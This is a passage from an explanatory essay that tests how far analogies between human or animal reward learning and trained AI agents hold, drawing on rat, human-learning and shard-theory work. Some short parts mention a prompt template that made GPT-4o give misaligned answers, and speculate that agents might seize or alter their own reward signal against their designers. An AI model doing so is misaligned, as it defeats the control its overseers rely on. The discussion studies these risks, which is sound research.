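People don't keep contexts entirely separate, either. *Cross-Context Value Dynamics* (Elbersgerd, Moneta and Schuck, 2025) reanalysed the choices of 37 people who were told on each trial whether an object's colour or its motion determined the reward. The participants chose correctly about 90% of the time, but the value of the irrelevant feature still affected how quickly they responded on later trials.

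### The salt-deprived rats

In all the theories so far, a cue gets its value from past outcomes. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes a case that doesn't fit these theories. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, 12 rats received, through a tube into the mouth, a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. The rats found it disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever. A second lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing.

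After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats to produce a strong need for salt, a state they had never experienced. The next day the researchers presented the levers alone, so the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Several days later, once their salt levels had recovered, most of the attraction had gone.

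Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats tasted the salt again. Robinson and Berridge instead combine the learned value r with the animal's current state, κ. Leaving out later rewards, the cue's value is

V = r + log κ

In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is zero and a learned value of −1 doesn't change. If the need for salt raises κ to 7.4, log κ is 2, and adding it raises the value to +1. Adding the same amount to every cue would have made the third lever attractive too, so κ must apply specifically to salt. The rats must therefore have remembered that the salt lever predicted saltiness, not just something bad.

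Other experiments suggest limits to this ability. In some studies, salt-deprived rats did not repeat actions that had once earned them salt until they had tasted it again while deprived. Robinson and Berridge think their rats behaved differently because the lever was a distinctive cue that could itself become attractive. Other studies found that salt-deprived rats do press a lever closely linked with salt.

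The result is consistent with some reinforcement learning accounts. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes a model in which the value of a reward depends on the body's current needs, and applies it to salt appetite. A planner that could calculate the value of salt in its new state would also approach the lever, but one that had only learned to predict rewards from past examples would have no evidence that salt was now worth having.

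These rats pursued a reward more strongly in an unfamiliar bodily state, which is the opposite of discounting. But the chamber and levers were the same. Wild animals often run short of salt, so rats may have evolved a response to this particular need. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how rats would treat a reward in an unfamiliar place.

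## How far the comparison with human learning holds

Shard theory began as an account of human values, and Pope and Turner then applied it to artificial agents. Their step from people to agents relies on an argument from analogy:

1. People learn what to value by reinforcement.
2. As a result, each of their values is strongest in contexts like those where it earned reward.
3. Artificial agents also learn by reinforcement.
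4. So their goals will also be strongest in contexts like those where they earned reward.

The conclusion could be false even if the three premises are true. People also have bodies, upbringings and a language, and any of these might make their values depend on context. The analogy works only if reinforcement itself causes this dependence.

### Whether people learn by reinforcement

People clearly learn by reinforcement in a broad sense, since they tend to repeat what has paid off. The comparison with reinforcement learning agents depends on a narrower claim, that reward directly strengthens whatever led to it, as in a policy-gradient agent. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) tested this claim on seven datasets with 594 participants. In six of the datasets, people learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each of several pictures.

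Every picture had two wrong keys. Someone who learns from failure should tend to avoid the wrong key they have tried more often. People did this when they had only a few pictures to learn. In four of the five datasets that included sets of six pictures, people's mistakes on those sets no longer seemed to depend on which wrong key they had already tried. The model that fitted best combined a fast working memory, which holds little and forgets quickly, with a slowly built habit of repeating whichever key the person has pressed, right or wrong.

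Such a habit can appear to learn from reward, although it can't do so on its own. Suppose a person relies on memory for half of their choices, and in those picks the better of two options 90% of the time. In the other half they follow habit, picking each option as often as they have chosen it before. If p is the long-run share of choices that go to the better option, then p = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.9. The habit comes to favour the better option as strongly as memory does, even though reward never strengthened it directly.

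Collins found no evidence of standard reinforcement learning in these tasks but doesn't rule it out elsewhere. A model with all three processes fitted worse but could still reproduce the pattern of mistakes. In other experiments, people were tested later, when working memory could no longer help, and their choices agreed with the standard account.

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* that how people and animals learn from reward is an unsolved problem. They had a language model write and improve short programs to predict choices, using data from people, rats, monkeys and flies. In all five datasets, the best programs predicted the choices of new subjects better than the models experts built by hand.

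In one of the tasks, people chose repeatedly among four options worth between 1 and 100 points. The discovered programs suggested that people overwrite an option's value with its latest payoff, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average. If so, only the latest payoff should encourage someone to repeat a choice, and earlier payoffs should encourage switching. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data. A standard learning rule predicts instead that earlier payoffs also encourage repetition.

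These results make it harder to argue that people and artificial agents share a known learning algorithm. But they come from short laboratory tasks, and people acquire values such as friendship over years, so the results don't rule out a role for reward in forming values.

### Whether human values depend on context

Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount to save a child far away. Pope and Turner's explanation is that people have mostly been rewarded for helping children face to face, so their drive to help is weaker in other situations.

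Pope and Turner were explaining behaviour that was already well known, and other explanations are possible. For example, someone beside the pond can see that their help is needed and will work, while a donor has to take both on trust. The animal experiments give more direct but mixed evidence. Rewarded actions often weakened in a new chamber, while responses to a trained signal usually carried over.

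Critics argue that shard theory covers only part of human learning. People also make conscious plans that connect one situation with another, so a person on a diet can refuse cake in a café they have never visited. Many of these plans draw on what other people have said or done. Pope and Turner acknowledge that their account leaves out culture, imitation and moral reasoning. One of them also conceded that the salt-deprived rats and new mothers' care for their young count against a version of the theory based purely on learning.

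In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that the theory treats the mind as close to a blank slate. Genetic influence on behavioural traits tends to increase with age, but Miller would expect it to decrease if experience built most values on top of a few simple innate rewards.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that an increase makes sense if genes affect what each person finds rewarding, because people with similar innate rewards would gradually come to live similar lives. Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, and said that the theory limits the ways genes can shape values more than the size of their effect. For example, genes can't easily wire fear directly to the concept of death, because each person's brain learns that concept and may store it in different neurons.

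These replies make the theory compatible with the evidence on heritability, but they also give innate rewards a larger role. Two people could have the same upbringing and acquire different values because they found different things rewarding. Knowing the contexts in which someone was rewarded is then not enough to predict what they will value.

People may also carry values in how they divide up their options. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up following Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer sees any reason to keep meat and dairy apart, but still plans lunch by asking which of the two to have. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might choose a different meal, so the old value still affects what she does.

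Aronowitz contrasts people with a robot whose designer chooses its categories to suit its reward. An observer who knows the reward learns nothing more about the robot's values from its categories. People's categories also come from their language, culture and past commitments, so people partly create their own contexts. An observer can't tell from the surroundings alone which earlier situations a person will treat as similar to the current one. Neural networks may resemble people more than the robot does, because they learn their own features and can keep some from earlier training.

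### Surroundings, inner states and prompts

The word "context" can also mean different things in the premises and the conclusion. In most of the rat experiments it meant the chamber, but for the salt-deprived rats the important change was in their bodies. In experiments with language models it usually means the prompt.

A prompt can contain the task itself, whereas the pattern on a chamber wall gives a rat no instructions. A model that responds differently to a new prompt may therefore be following new instructions. This wouldn't show that its goals depend on context, just as writing formally when asked to doesn't show that a person's goals do.

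The finding that animals respond less in a new chamber is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a new request. A closer comparison would be an experiment that changes only details irrelevant to the task, such as the Python template that made GPT-4o give misaligned answers again.

### Why a shared equation is not enough

Psychologists and machine learning researchers use some of the same equations, but this does not show that people and agents learn in the same way, because an equation can describe behaviour without describing the process behind it. In the example of habit and memory, a reinforcement learning model could fit the person's choices well without describing how the person made them.

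An equation that fits one person's behaviour in two tasks may measure different things in each. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 the same three learning tasks. They fitted a reinforcement learning model to each task and compared the learning rates, which measure how far each result moves a person's estimate. The last column of the table shows what these rates would mean for a simple learner whose estimate starts at 0 and who receives three rewards of 1.

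| Task | Average learning rate after good results | Estimate after three rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Match pictures to keys, with reliable feedback | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Match butterflies to flowers, with unreliable feedback | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Find a coin in one of two boxes, which sometimes swap | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Part of the difference may arise because the model for the first task also included working memory. But people's learning rates in one task didn't reliably predict their rates in another, and in some cases the rates changed with age in opposite directions. Measures of how randomly people chose were more consistent. If a learning rate doesn't describe the same process in one person across three tasks, a similar rate in a neural network would be weak evidence that it learns like a person.

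In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about using reinforcement learning to explain biology, but want researchers to change how they use it. Studies usually report the best or average agent, whereas animals of the same species differ consistently from one another. The paper pairs ideas from reinforcement learning with possible biological counterparts, such as random seeds with chance variation in development. These pairings suggest what to model, but they aren't evidence that reinforcement learning and biology work alike.

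Individual differences also matter for the argument from analogy. "People pursue a reward less in unfamiliar places" could be true on average while many people do the opposite, and an agent that resembled one of those people would be just as human-like in this respect.

### The untried drug

Many people who have never taken an addictive drug don't want to, even though the drug would strongly activate the brain's reward system. By analogy, an agent may not want a reward that it has never received. Turner and Byrnes both use this example.

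Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, distinguishes the reward that an experience produces from the learned value that a person uses to judge a plan beforehand. He uses this distinction to explain why someone might decline a drug that would be highly rewarding. If the drug would produce a reward of 100 but its learned value is −5, the person declines it. If they took it once and the learned value moved a tenth of the way towards the reward, it would rise to 5.5 and they would want the drug again.

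Turner uses the case to argue that trained agents won't necessarily try to take control of their own reward signal. Byrnes takes it as a warning that an agent might change its own rewards to fit its learned values, as some people with an alcohol addiction do when they take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. A designer who relied on rewards to control the agent would not want this.

Neither argument explains why the drug's learned value is negative. Lack of experience might leave that value near zero. Novelty alone is a poor explanation for refusing the drug, because many people would like to try an equally unfamiliar fruit if they heard it was delicious. People have other reasons to refuse the drug. It threatens things they already care about, they have usually heard that it is harmful, and their friends and family may disapprove.

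An artificial agent might share only some of these reasons. It could have existing aims, like Turner's rubbish-collecting agent, but it might know nothing about harm and not care about social norms. One critic of Byrnes's reasoning suggested that evolution, not learning within a lifetime, made people care about real outcomes more than reward. If so, an agent trained from scratch might lack this preference.

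The comparison could also fail because of the agent's design. A planner that ranked plans by predicted reward would take the drug if it predicted the reward of 100, and an agent with an exploration bonus might also try it.

The drug case shows that learning from reward doesn't necessarily make a learner want every available reward. It is less relevant to whether agents discount a familiar reward in an unfamiliar setting, because the drug itself is new. For a closer human parallel to the coin in the red room, we would ask whether someone wants their usual coffee less in an unfamiliar city.

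### Differences that affect what carries over

People receive rewards throughout their lives. Suppose someone arrives in a new city and at first values its cafés at half their true worth. If each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the estimate and the true worth, 20 visits will close about 88% of the original gap. An agent with frozen parameters and no useful memory would close none of it. Hesitation that is temporary in a person could therefore be permanent in a deployed agent, as could pursuit of the wrong thing.

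People also have innate circuits that evaluate new experiences. For example, a fruit can be rewarding the first time someone tastes it. An artificial agent's reward function similarly evaluates the agent's experiences during training, but it is usually absent once people start using the agent.

Some of these innate rewards appear to be social. Byrnes gives the example of seeing someone queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn only that queueing leads to ice cream, but most people are also somewhat inclined to copy others, especially people they admire. If such drives help human kindness generalise to new situations, rewarding an agent for kind behaviour in training might not have the same effect.

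Bodily needs complicate the comparison further because they change what a reward is worth. A hungry person may treat a meal differently from a full person in the same room. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* notes that people's desires can also change in real time and conflict with one another, which a simple model of a planning agent leaves out. Because people's needs change while an agent's reward function often stays fixed, a study of people in a new place has to check that stress or loss of appetite didn't cause the result.

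Language models also differ from people in that they first learn to imitate human text by predicting it, before they receive any reward. When the next letter in the text is "a", training makes the model more likely to produce "a" itself. People have no such direct route from observing to acting, and imitate when they want to. As Byrnes points out, someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does.

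Human-like behaviour in a language model is hard to interpret because the model may have learned it from text written by people. If a model helps a nearby stranger more readily than a distant one, for example, the resemblance to human behaviour does not show that reinforcement produced the pattern in both cases. A maze agent trained from random starting weights would give clearer evidence, though about a much simpler system.

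Finally, a person has experiences one at a time, while a training algorithm can combine thousands of episodes in a single update. Govoni and colleagues discuss the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids something after one bad result and so never finds out that it is usually safe. Suppose touching a stove gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten and −5 otherwise, averaging 0.4. One person in ten gets burned on the first try and might never touch a stove again. In a batch of 1,000 attempts, about 100 end in burns, but the average reward still favours touching.

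Training in parallel should make an agent less dependent than a person on chance events early in learning. It also lets one update draw on many contexts, but only those in the batch. An agent may still settle into a habit if it explores too little.

### What the comparison can still do

Human learning can be a counterexample to claims that something is impossible. Pope and Turner point out that people are the only known general intelligences with human-compatible values. Anyone who argues that learning from reward can't produce such values has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to people. Byrnes replies that sociopaths grow up in the same societies as everyone else, so innate rewards probably matter too, and that nobody yet knows how to write those rewards into an agent's reward function.

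The comparison can also suggest what to look for in agents. Psychologists discovered blocking in animals long before Brown and Young found a similar effect in their maze agents. The animal studies gave a reason to expect the effect, but experiments with the agents were needed to show that it occurred.

Researchers could base a similar experiment on the untried-drug case. They would train agents in mazes where each object carries a label showing its reward, then add a new object with a much larger number on its label. In one version, taking the new object would have no other effect. In the other, it would remove all the familiar objects but still leave the agent with more reward overall. Agents that took the new object only in the first version would probably be protecting what they already pursued. If agents ignored it in both versions, lack of experience would be a better explanation, provided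 they could read the label and reach the object.

Researchers could have people play the same game for points, then use Kasenberg and colleagues' method to find programs that predict the choices of the people and the agents. They could then change the maze's appearance and test whether a program fitted to people's choices also predicts the agents' choices. Accurate predictions in the new maze would be better evidence of similar learning than a good fit in the old one, where quite different processes could lead to the same choices.
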